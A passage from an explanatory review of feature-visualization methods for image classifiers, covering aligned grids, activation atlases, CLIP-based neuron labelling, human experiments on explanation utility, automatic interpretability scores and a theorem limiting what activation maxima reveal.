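In the earlier dog-and-cat example with four positions, the amounts of the first group were 3, 1, 1 and 0, and those of the second were 0, 0, 1 and 2. Dividing by the largest values gives memberships of 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0 for the first group and 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 for the second. The picture for position 3, where the animals overlap, therefore comes from

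0.7 · U₃ + 0.5 · (0.33 · G₁ + 0.5 · G₂)

where U₃ is its own set of parameters and G₁ and G₂ are the group images.

A little arithmetic shows how strongly the groups tie pictures together. Suppose two snout pictures belong fully to one group and to no other, and the program takes plain gradient steps. A picture's own parameters move it by 0.7² = 0.49 times its own gradient. The group image moves it by 0.5² = 0.25 times the sum of both gradients. If one picture has a gradient of 3 towards facing right and the other has a gradient of 1 towards facing left, the second picture's movement to the right is

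0.49 × (−1) + 0.25 × (3 − 1) = 0.01

It has stopped turning left. If a third picture in the group also has a gradient of 3 to the right, the movement becomes 0.76. The pictures with the strongest gradients therefore tend to set the layout for the whole group. Pictures in other groups are unaffected.

The aligned grid is easier to read, but its pictures are less independent evidence. Two pictures may look alike because the network responded similarly at the two positions, or because the factorization put them in the same group and the program drew them from the same group image. Usually both are true, since the groups come from the activations. But the researcher chooses the number of groups, and with too few, the program would draw rather different things from a single group image.

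### Aligned interpolation

The same method can show how two channels interact. The program optimizes each picture in a row for a different mixture of the two channels' activations, A and B, given by (1 − t) · A + t · B. With five pictures, t might be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the first picture shows only channel A, the last only channel B, and the middle three a blend.

If the program optimizes each picture separately, the eyes jump to new places from one frame to the next, which hides the smaller changes that come from the objective. With shared parameters, the eyes mostly stay in place, so the reader can watch what happens to one spot as the weight moves from one channel to the other.

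The final animation in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* also uses a penalty on differences between neighbouring frames. Unlike shared parameters, this penalty changes the objective, so optimization may produce a frame with a lower activation that looks more like the next frame. The animation can therefore be smoother than the change in what the channels respond to.

Shared parameters don't change the objective, but they can also lead the optimization to a worse solution. The four solutions in the toy problem are equally good, but the peaks of a real objective differ in height. Suppose the loss for y is (y² − 1)² + 0.1y, which makes the solution near −1 slightly better than the one near 1. If y starts at −0.1 and is optimized on its own, it ends near −1 with a loss of about −0.1. If it is tied to x as before, it ends near 1 with a loss of about 0.1.

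Alignment can also suggest a connection that isn't there. If a swirl in the first frame gradually becomes an eye in the last, the program may have put the eye where the swirl already was, even if the network doesn't treat swirls and eyes as related. A researcher can check by optimizing the same frames separately from several starting points and comparing the results with the aligned frames. Blends that appear only in the aligned frames are probably products of the alignment. If the separate frames reach much higher activations, the aligned ones are missing something that increases activation.

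### Activation atlases

An activation grid covers only one photograph. To survey a whole layer, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* combines activations from a million photographs into a single map:

1. Run a million random training images through InceptionV1 and take the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Place the vectors on a flat map with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, tries to keep similar items close together.
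3. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Optimize one picture for each average.
5. Label each cell with the class that its activations support most, using activation times gradient as the estimate.

The pictures share an activation space and a map, but not image parameters. To keep each picture close to its average vector v, the program maximizes

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

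where h is the activation vector that the picture produces. This is the ordinary dot product multiplied by the cosine similarity n times. Suppose v is (1, 0), and one picture produces (4, 3) while another produces (3, 0). The dot product favours the first, by 4 to 3, even though much of its activation lies outside the chosen direction. With n = 2, the scores are 4 × 0.8² = 2.56 and 3 × 1² = 3, so the second picture wins.

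The atlas of mixed4c has animal heads in one corner. Below them are fur and the backs of animals, then legs, then bare ground, which turns into beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. In mixed4d, the activations that support "fireboat" form clusters of windows, cranes and water, and the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. The map therefore shows which features the network combines for one class or reuses for another, which pictures of individual channels would not show.

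Averaging makes a million vectors readable, but it can hide rare features. If a cell contains 99 cats at (4, 0) and one car at (3, 3), its average is (3.99, 0.03), and the picture will show only a cat. Averaging can also create false features. A cell with equal numbers of cats at (4, 0) and fences at (0, 4) has an average of (2, 2), which points exactly in the car direction, although no photograph in the cell contained a car. UMAP should keep such different vectors apart, so the risk is greatest with large cells. The article compares choosing the cell size to choosing the bins of a histogram, and says that a bad choice can hide important features.

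The people in the atlas have fairly uniform skin colour, which the article suggests may reflect the training photographs. That may be right, but averaging would also reduce variation within each cell. We can't tell from the atlas alone which explanation is right, but we could find out by looking at the photographs behind the cells.

The layout can also mislead, because UMAP has to fit hundreds of dimensions into two and can't preserve all the distances. The article traces paths across the map along which, for example, the number of fruits seems to increase, but notes that nobody knows how these paths run through the original activation space. Different settings can also give a very different map, and atlases of two layers put similar features in unrelated places. The researchers tried clustering the vectors directly instead, but judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret.

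### Errors that the atlases exposed

The best evidence for atlases comes from predictions that the researchers tested on the network itself. To compare two similar classes, they arranged features by how much more each one supported one class than the other, then looked for features that seemed out of place.

Comparing "scuba diver" with "snorkel" revealed a round, shiny, metallic shape that strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seems to use a locomotive detector to recognize air tanks. Comparing "great white shark" with "grey whale" revealed a feature that supported "baseball". This feature apparently responds both to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's label to "great white shark", and enlarging the ball then changed the label to "baseball".

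The researchers then tried ten such patches on 1,000 training images of that class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two out of five images, or one in two if the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that the patch wasn't working merely by covering the original object.

These tests matter because their results don't depend on whether the picture in the atlas is accurate. People used the atlas to form hypotheses about the network, and the hypotheses were often right. But the researchers chose the class pairs and patches themselves, and they say that not every comparison reveals patches like these. A noise patch is also a weak comparison for judging the atlas. A better comparison would be patches chosen by people who had seen only photographs or pictures of single channels, since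 anyone might guess without the atlas that noodles make a frying pan look more like a wok.

### Placing neurons in another model's space

An atlas is little use for comparing two networks, because each network has its own activation space. Some newer methods place the neurons of different networks in the space of a third model, usually CLIP, which represents images and texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers.

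In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) represent each neuron (here, a whole channel) by photographs rather than optimized pictures, because optimized pictures often look unlike the data the network was trained on. They take the 30 or so photographs that activate the neuron most, crop each one to the part that matters for the activation, run the crops through CLIP, and average the results. This gives each neuron one vector, so a researcher can map the neurons with UMAP or search them by typing a word.

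The search compares the CLIP vector for the word with the vector for each neuron. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over photographs. The network also had over a hundred neurons related to dogs, but none for Angus or Hereford cattle. Another ResNet50 with less training used one mop-like neuron for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The better-trained network had a separate neuron for the Komondor.

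Dreyer and colleagues also checked whether the features they found affect the network's output. Neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed to the "ox" score, presumably because these often appear in photographs of oxen. The researchers then generated images that contained these things but no ox. When the images contained only one of the three, their "ox" scores were still easy to tell apart from those of real ox photographs. When they contained all three, the network ranked "ox" among its top five labels for over half of the images, but a real ox photograph still had a higher "ox" score than a generated image in about 91 percent of pairs.

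The second test used a VGG-16 network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The map showed neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but made the network only slightly less sensitive to these distractions. When the researchers added a red tint, accuracy on images without melanoma still fell by more than 20 percentage points. Retraining the network on images with artificial distractions worked much better. The map therefore helped find the problem, but the neurons it identified were not the whole cause, probably because other neurons carried some of the same information.

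SemanticLens appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on August 14, 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the institute behind it. Later work has addressed two of its weaknesses.

Averaging is one of them, as it is for atlases. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because many of its top photographs show cats in cartons. For each of these photographs, they find a similar one that activates the neuron less than average, such as a cat without a carton. They then subtract what the two have in common:

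v = p − γ (p · q) q

Here p and q are the CLIP vectors of the strongly and weakly activating photographs, both of length 1, and γ sets how much to subtract. Suppose CLIP had only two dimensions, one for cartons and one for cats. Then p, for a cat in a carton, might be (0.6, 0.8), and q, for a cat alone, might be (0, 1). Without the subtraction, "cat" scores higher than "carton", 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 0.5, the result is (0.6, 0.4), and "carton" scores higher. Subtracting too much can remove part of the right answer if the two ideas overlap in CLIP.

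To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each label and measured how strongly the neuron responded, both on its own scale and compared with unrelated images. They report that the contrasting photographs made labels more specific and more faithful to the neurons. This is a better test than asking whether a label seems to fit the top photographs, because a carton neuron mislabelled "cat" should respond weakly to generated cats.

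The other weakness is relying on the strongest activations, because a neuron can activate strongly without having much effect on the output. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a linear map from a layer's activations to CLIP's space, using both the image and the label that the network gave it. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, the map is trained on the photograph of the husky and the word "wolf". To place one neuron in CLIP's space, *MICLIP* feeds the map an activation vector in which only that neuron is active.

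Learning from the network's labels connects the map to the output, but only by correlation. Testing whether a neuron affects the output requires changing its activation, which Shi and colleagues do in separate experiments. They test the accuracy of their descriptions on the final layer, where the right description of a neuron is its class name. Accuracy there is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of accuracy in the middle layers, where nobody knows the right descriptions in advance.

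A single point on a map also poorly describes a neuron with several meanings. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman et al., 2025) approximates each neuron's effect on CLIP's output with one direction in CLIP's space, but describing that direction in words often takes several unrelated ideas, such as ships and cars. Learned features may suit such maps better. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) presents DinoVision, an interactive UMAP map of 32,000 features from DINOv2, though the paper cautions against trusting the map's large-scale clusters.

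All the methods that use CLIP's embedding space also rely on its measure of similarity. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish have similar meanings, but a classifier may use them for different purposes. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) note that researchers rarely inspect how such spaces are organized. They found a persistent trade-off between a model's accuracy and the plausibility of its concept hierarchy.

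The problem is worse for unusual images. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that sparse images with no recognizable content can match chosen targets in the spaces of both OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3. Optimized pictures are also unusual, so their positions in these spaces are less reliable than those of photographs. This supports SemanticLens's use of photographs, although that choice means the map no longer includes optimized pictures.

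### Has anyone measured the gain in readability?

Nobody seems to have published a user study of activation grids or atlases. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* argue for their designs with examples. Görgün and colleagues asked people to judge pictures made by different methods, but did not test whether arranging many pictures in a grid or on a map helped.

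The SemanticLens researchers recruited over 218 people to test whether their automatic scores for properties such as the clarity of a neuron's photographs agreed with human judgement. The correlations were above 0.74, which supports using the scores to compare neurons. This result doesn't show that people understand a network better with the map than without it.

The closest study of an interface is about language models. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool for exploring sparse autoencoder features and tests it with 12 computer science students. All of them had taken part in research on language models, and most knew sparse autoencoders well, so the study is weak evidence of how well other people could use an atlas of an image classifier.

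Testing whether these grids help people predict the network's behavior would not be difficult. Researchers could show one group an aligned grid, another an unaligned grid of the same photograph, and a third only the photograph, then ask everyone which of two patches would change the network's label. Checking the answers against the network's output could reveal whether a grid makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

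## Do the pictures tell people what a neuron really does?

If a picture tells people what a neuron does, it should help them predict how the neuron will respond to images they have not seen. Nobody seems to have tested this for grids or atlases, but researchers have tested it several times for pictures of single channels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the quantity to measure "explanation utility":

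utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people are right 60 percent of the time without a picture and 67 percent with one, the picture's utility is the difference, 7 percentage points. Subtracting the 60 percent excludes answers that people could have guessed without the picture.

Most of these experiments use "unit" for a whole channel, and take its activation to be the average over all positions.

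### Which of two photographs activates the channel more?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested pictures of InceptionV1 channels made with the 2017 method. Participants saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other. In the middle were two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and participants had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly.

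In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly 82 percent of the time with optimized pictures as references and 92 percent of the time with photographs. Without references, they scored close to 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. They also felt more confident with photographs and reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

The optimized pictures therefore helped by roughly 30 points in this task, a large amount. Photographs did better, which was surprising because the researchers had included them only as a simple baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap widened, with scores of 72 percent for optimized pictures and 91 percent for photographs. When people saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored 64 percent with an optimized picture and 73 percent with a photograph.

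Neither participants' inexperience nor the choice of channels explains the pictures' shortcomings. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. People did only slightly better on channels hand-picked for their clear pictures, mostly from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

A third, more serious excuse is that the two new images were photographs, so people could match them to other photographs by general appearance, without working out what the channel detects. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but it doesn't settle whether the optimized pictures contain less information or are just harder to match.

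### Which part of the photograph matters?

A different task removes most of this advantage. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different place. One square lowered the channel's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. General appearance is little help because both copies come from the same photograph.

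The task also tests the claim that optimization separates causes from correlates. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eye and not to its whole face should be able to tell which square lowers the channel's activation more.

The researchers recruited 50 people for each of five conditions:

- nine optimized pictures
- nine photographs that strongly activate the channel
- five such photographs and four optimized pictures
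- nine photographs, blurred everywhere except in the patch that matters most to the channel
- no reference images

People were right 60 percent of the time with no references, 67 percent with optimized pictures (68 in the paper's abstract), and 66 to 67 percent with the other three kinds of reference. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest.

The optimized pictures therefore had a utility of about 7 points, and so did ordinary photographs. Simple rules that ignore the channel came close. Always choosing the copy in which less of the main object is covered was right 63 percent of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area.

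These results count against the claim that optimized pictures give people special insight into causes. They are weaker evidence that the pictures contain no such information, because the test may have been too hard for any reference to help much. Each of the nine blurred photographs directly indicated the important patch, and people still did no better. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the other participants by only 1 to 6 points. Each square was 90 pixels wide, about a sixth of the area of InceptionV1's input, so it could not cover an eye and leave the rest of a small face visible. People also tended to do better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more.

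How the pictures are made may also matter, since MACO pictures significantly helped people with this task for class outputs, while 2017-style pictures did not. Görgün and colleagues ran a similar test of VITAL but did not report a utility.

### Are larger networks easier to interpret?

Both experiments used InceptionV1, which researchers had chosen for its unusually meaningful neurons. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Some had been trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images and others on 400 million images from the web. The study covered 767 units and had more than 1,900 participants.

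With photographs as references, people scored around 80 percent on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People scored higher with photographs than with optimized pictures on every network tested with both. The researchers left vision transformers out of the tests with optimized pictures because the usual method produced no coherent images for them.

People did significantly better with the optimized pictures from one network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, than with those from an ordinary ResNet-50. Photographs were still much more helpful, but the improvement fits the earlier finding that networks trained this way give less noisy visualizations.

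A further experiment on two of the networks made the task slightly harder. The two new photographs had previously come from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Now the strongly activating one was less extreme, though it still activated the unit more than about 99 percent of images do. The reference images were as extreme as before. Accuracy fell almost to 50 percent with optimized pictures as references, and fell sharply but less far with photographs.

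This result is the strongest evidence against the pictures, because photographs at the 99th percentile are far more common than those that activate a unit most strongly. The comparison could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at the very top of its range and to another just below. A separate peak of very strong activations would have suggested this, but Zimmermann and colleagues found none. However, a single smooth peak does not rule it out, because a polysemantic unit can respond to cats and cars at overlapping strengths.

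Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy with optimized pictures. People's confident answers were more often correct than their less confident ones for at most two networks, compared with nearly every network when they saw photographs.

### A control experiment from 2026

People can also pass the two-photograph task by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and one of the new photographs shows corn, a participant can choose the other one knowing only that the unit is not a corn detector.

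In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They kept the weakly activating photographs from the 2023 task but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it detects. People should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

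Subtracting these baselines reverses the order of the two networks. ResNet-50 scored 83 percent in 2023 and the transformer 80, but the transformer is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. Small differences between networks in the 2023 study are therefore unreliable. The control used photographs, so it gives no baseline for optimized pictures. But elimination can't fully explain why photographs did better than optimized pictures in 2020, because they also did better when people saw no weakly activating images.

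Colin and colleagues then designed a task in which participants couldn't find the answer by eliminating a wrong one. They studied sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature responds in each. Then they saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to respond.

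The score compares the activation at the clicked pixel with the rest of the photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower activation than the clicked one, and m the share of pixels below the average activation. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

Suppose a feature responds in one small area, so that 80 percent of the pixels are below average and m = 0.8. A click with p = 0.9 scores 0.75, and a click with p = 0.4 scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a spot of average activation. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average only 0.35 for this feature.

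The median score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 86 for a transformer trained to classify ImageNet and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models. People clearly learned something about where these features respond. But they saw the optimized picture together with the photographs and the heatmaps, so the experiment can't show how much the picture contributed.

In a companion task, people described features in their own words. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least from one person to the next. People also scored lowest on DINOv2's features for clicking in the right place.

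### Scoring units without people

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, by the 2023 study's estimate. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

For each of the two new images, the program computes its average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the image that really does activate the unit strongly and Δ₋ for the other. The probability of a correct choice is

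p = σ(α · (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is the sigmoid function and α sets how quickly a difference in similarity turns into confidence. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of images.

For example, the strongly activating image might have a similarity of 0.6 to the first set and 0.3 to the second, which gives Δ₊ = 0.3. If the other image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, then Δ₋ = −0.1. With α = 5, p is σ(5 × 0.4) = σ(2), or about 0.88.

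The scores agree well with people's. Across the units from the 2023 study, the correlation was 0.80, and noise in the human scores would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. To test the score's predictions on new units, the researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks and recruited 236 people to do the task. High-scoring units were easier for people than random units, and low-scoring units were harder.

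The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of around −0.5. In a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained themselves, the average score rose steeply during the first pass through the training images, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with detectors that are harder to understand. In a first trial, sparse autoencoder features showed no systematic improvement over the original units.

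DreamSim compares only how images look, not what a unit detects, yet it reproduces human scores almost as well as the noise allows. People may therefore be solving the task in much the same way. If so, a high score means that the images that activate a unit look alike, which is useful to know but falls short of understanding the unit. The DreamSim score is also open to the shortcut by elimination, because it uses the weakly activating references too.

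Other automatic scores measure slightly different things. For example, Dreyer and colleagues have one score for how clearly a neuron's photographs share a theme and another for whether the photographs contain several distinct meanings.

### Does a network process the pictures as it processes photographs?

The human experiments can't show whether a picture is misleading or whether people are misreading an accurate one. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues examined the network instead. They argue that if a picture explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do on the way to the "cat" output.

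They tested this on an ordinary, unmodified InceptionV1, using pictures of its class outputs because the right answer for those is known. For each layer, they compared three kinds of pair:

1. two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
2. two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
3. a photograph of a class and the optimized picture for that class

They measured the similarity of each pair's activations with Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the activations and ignores their exact sizes. Writing r for the average correlation, they put the result on a common scale:

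normalized similarity = (r for picture and photograph − r for different classes) / (r for same class − r for different classes)

A value of 1 means the network's responses to the picture and to a photograph of the class are as similar as its responses to two photographs of that class. A value of 0 means they are only as similar as its responses to photographs of different classes. If the correlations were 0.50 for photographs of the same class, 0.30 for photographs of different classes, and 0.32 for the picture and photographs of the class, the normalized similarity would be (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

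The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Low similarity in the earliest layers is not a major concern, since a generated picture can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. It is a more serious problem in the middle layers, where the detectors respond to parts of objects. In those layers, the network's response to a photograph of a cat was about as similar to its response to a photograph of a pizza as to its response to a generated "cat" picture.

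The evidence from Geirhos and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The correlation counts every unit in a layer equally, including those that hardly affect the class score. Cat photographs also share sofas, carpets and windows, which makes them more similar to each other. A picture without these would have a lower correlation, even though optimization is supposed to leave them out. Repeated copies of a feature may also produce activations unlike those of any photograph. Restricting the comparison to the units that contribute most to the class score would show how much these effects matter.

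The test also covered only class outputs and the 2017 method. A channel in mixed4a has fewer layers below it, and its pictures look simpler, so the result may not apply there. Still, a similarity near 0 through most of the network is a poor result, and the researchers recommend that anyone who proposes a new method run the same test.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations no longer match its behaviour on photographs. An auditor should therefore not rely on the pictures to vet a network somebody else trained.

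### What can anyone infer from a maximum?

Geirhos and colleagues proved that even if the optimizer always found the image that activates a unit most, this would guarantee very little about how the unit responds to other images.

In this set-up, an image x consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function f that turns the image into an activation, also between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization gives the reader the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with the activations themselves, f_min and f_max. The reader may then use any rule to predict f(x) for other images.

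A reader who predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every image is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. According to the theorem, for many classes of function, no rule guarantees a smaller maximum error. For any rule and any function f in such a class, the class contains another function with exactly the same visualization for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

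Two simple functions show why. Let x be a single number, such as the contrast of an eye in an otherwise blank image. Neuron f responds in proportion to the contrast, so f(x) = x. Neuron g barely responds until the contrast is nearly perfect:

g(x) = x/9 + (80/9) · max(0, x − 0.9)

| Contrast x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons have their minimum at a contrast of 0 and their maximum at a contrast of 1, with the same activations at those points, so their visualizations are identical. At a contrast of 0.9, g is near its minimum and the other neuron is near its maximum, so any single prediction for that contrast is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. If g stayed low until even closer to 1, the unavoidable error would approach 0.5.

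Neuron g needs only one ReLU. Networks with many ReLUs can be flat in one region and steep in another in a huge number of ways, so knowing that f comes from a neural network doesn't help. Nor does knowing that training minimized the network's errors on its training data. More specific knowledge is necessary, and most kinds are still not enough:

| What the reader knows about f | Can the reader predict f(x)? | Can the reader tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
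|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a trained neural network | No | No |
| It changes by at most L per unit of distance | No | Only if L is small |
| It is monotonic, convex or made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Here "linear" allows an added constant. People assume without noticing that similar images produce similar activations, and the limit L makes that assumption precise. If L is 1.2 in the example, the activation at a contrast of 0.9 must be at least 1 − 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.88, which rules out g. If L is 10, the activation there could be anything from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples suggest that L is large in ordinary classifiers, because tiny changes to an image can completely change the network's answer.

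The picture of a linear neuron earlier in this account revealed its weights because the length of the whole image was limited. In the result for linear functions, each pixel has its own limit instead, so the best image is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. For example, the functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. But if only the first pixel is white, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

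The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not estimate how often the pictures mislead people in practice. Training might produce many neurons like f and few like g. The same kind of argument applies to photographs, because without assumptions about the function, its responses to nine photographs do not determine its response to a tenth. So the proof gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimized pictures.

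It also assumes the reader has only the picture. A researcher with the network can run it at a contrast of 0.9 and see immediately whether the neuron behaves like f or like g.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

A common defence is that the pictures are for suggesting ideas, which researchers then have to test. Geirhos and colleagues agree with this much, and recommend the method for exploration but not confirmation.

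Some pictures have led to correct predictions. Researchers used the activation atlas to predict that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale might make InceptionV1 label it a great white shark, and it did. The two-photograph experiments also support the view that the pictures are informative, because people who saw optimized pictures did much better than chance when the photographs were at the extremes of the neuron's activation.

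But photographs suggest ideas too, and people did better with them in that task. The case for optimized pictures depends on their suggesting hypotheses that photographs would not. For example, the optimized pictures of one channel contained flower-like shapes, although its top photographs contained only dogs. Nobody seems to have counted such cases. A fairer test would be to give one group optimized pictures and another group photographs, ask both what a channel detects, and compare how many of their answers hold up when tested on the network.

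In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 experiment, people's confidence was only weakly linked to their accuracy, so researchers who test only the ideas they doubt about what a neuron does will miss many wrong ones.

### Reading the pictures beside photographs

Supporters of the method have long advised combining it with real images. As Geirhos and colleagues note, *Feature Visualization* acknowledged that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

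The 2021 occlusion experiment tested a simple version of this advice. People who saw five photographs and four optimized pictures did no better than people who saw nine of either kind. That counts against the idea that the two kinds of image are much more informative together, at least for this task. But all nine images came from the top of the channel's range, so the experiment did not test the more demanding advice to look at photographs from the whole range.

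The wider range would probably help. In the example above, one photograph with a contrast of 0.9 is enough to tell f from g. The sharp drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile also suggests that people learn little about moderate activations from extreme ones. Borowski and colleagues found that people tended to do better when they saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones, although elimination may explain some of that improvement. None of the experiments described here gave people reference images from the middle of the range to help them predict activations there.

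Looking at the whole range of activations also makes it harder to oversimplify what a neuron does. Nick Cammarata checked one curve detector by hand, and someone who had seen only its top images would have thought it responded more exclusively to curves than it does.

### Checking by intervention

If a picture suggests that a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a researcher can also test this by covering the eyes in twenty photographs, covering the noses in another copy of each, and comparing the activations. The low scores in the occlusion experiment are a reason to run this test, because they show that people predict activations poorly, and the test measures activations directly.

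This defence is the most convincing of the three because it doesn't depend on the picture being right. In the work on curve detectors, for example, the tests with rotated images, artificial drawings and a hand-built network could have failed independently of one another, and together they are much stronger evidence than any picture could be.

Interventions also have weaknesses. A grey square over an eye removes the eye but adds four straight edges, which a channel may respond to, so a careful researcher would try several ways of covering it. A successful check also confirms only the idea that someone thought to test. Covering the cats in a thousand photographs would show that unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, but not that it also responds to cars.
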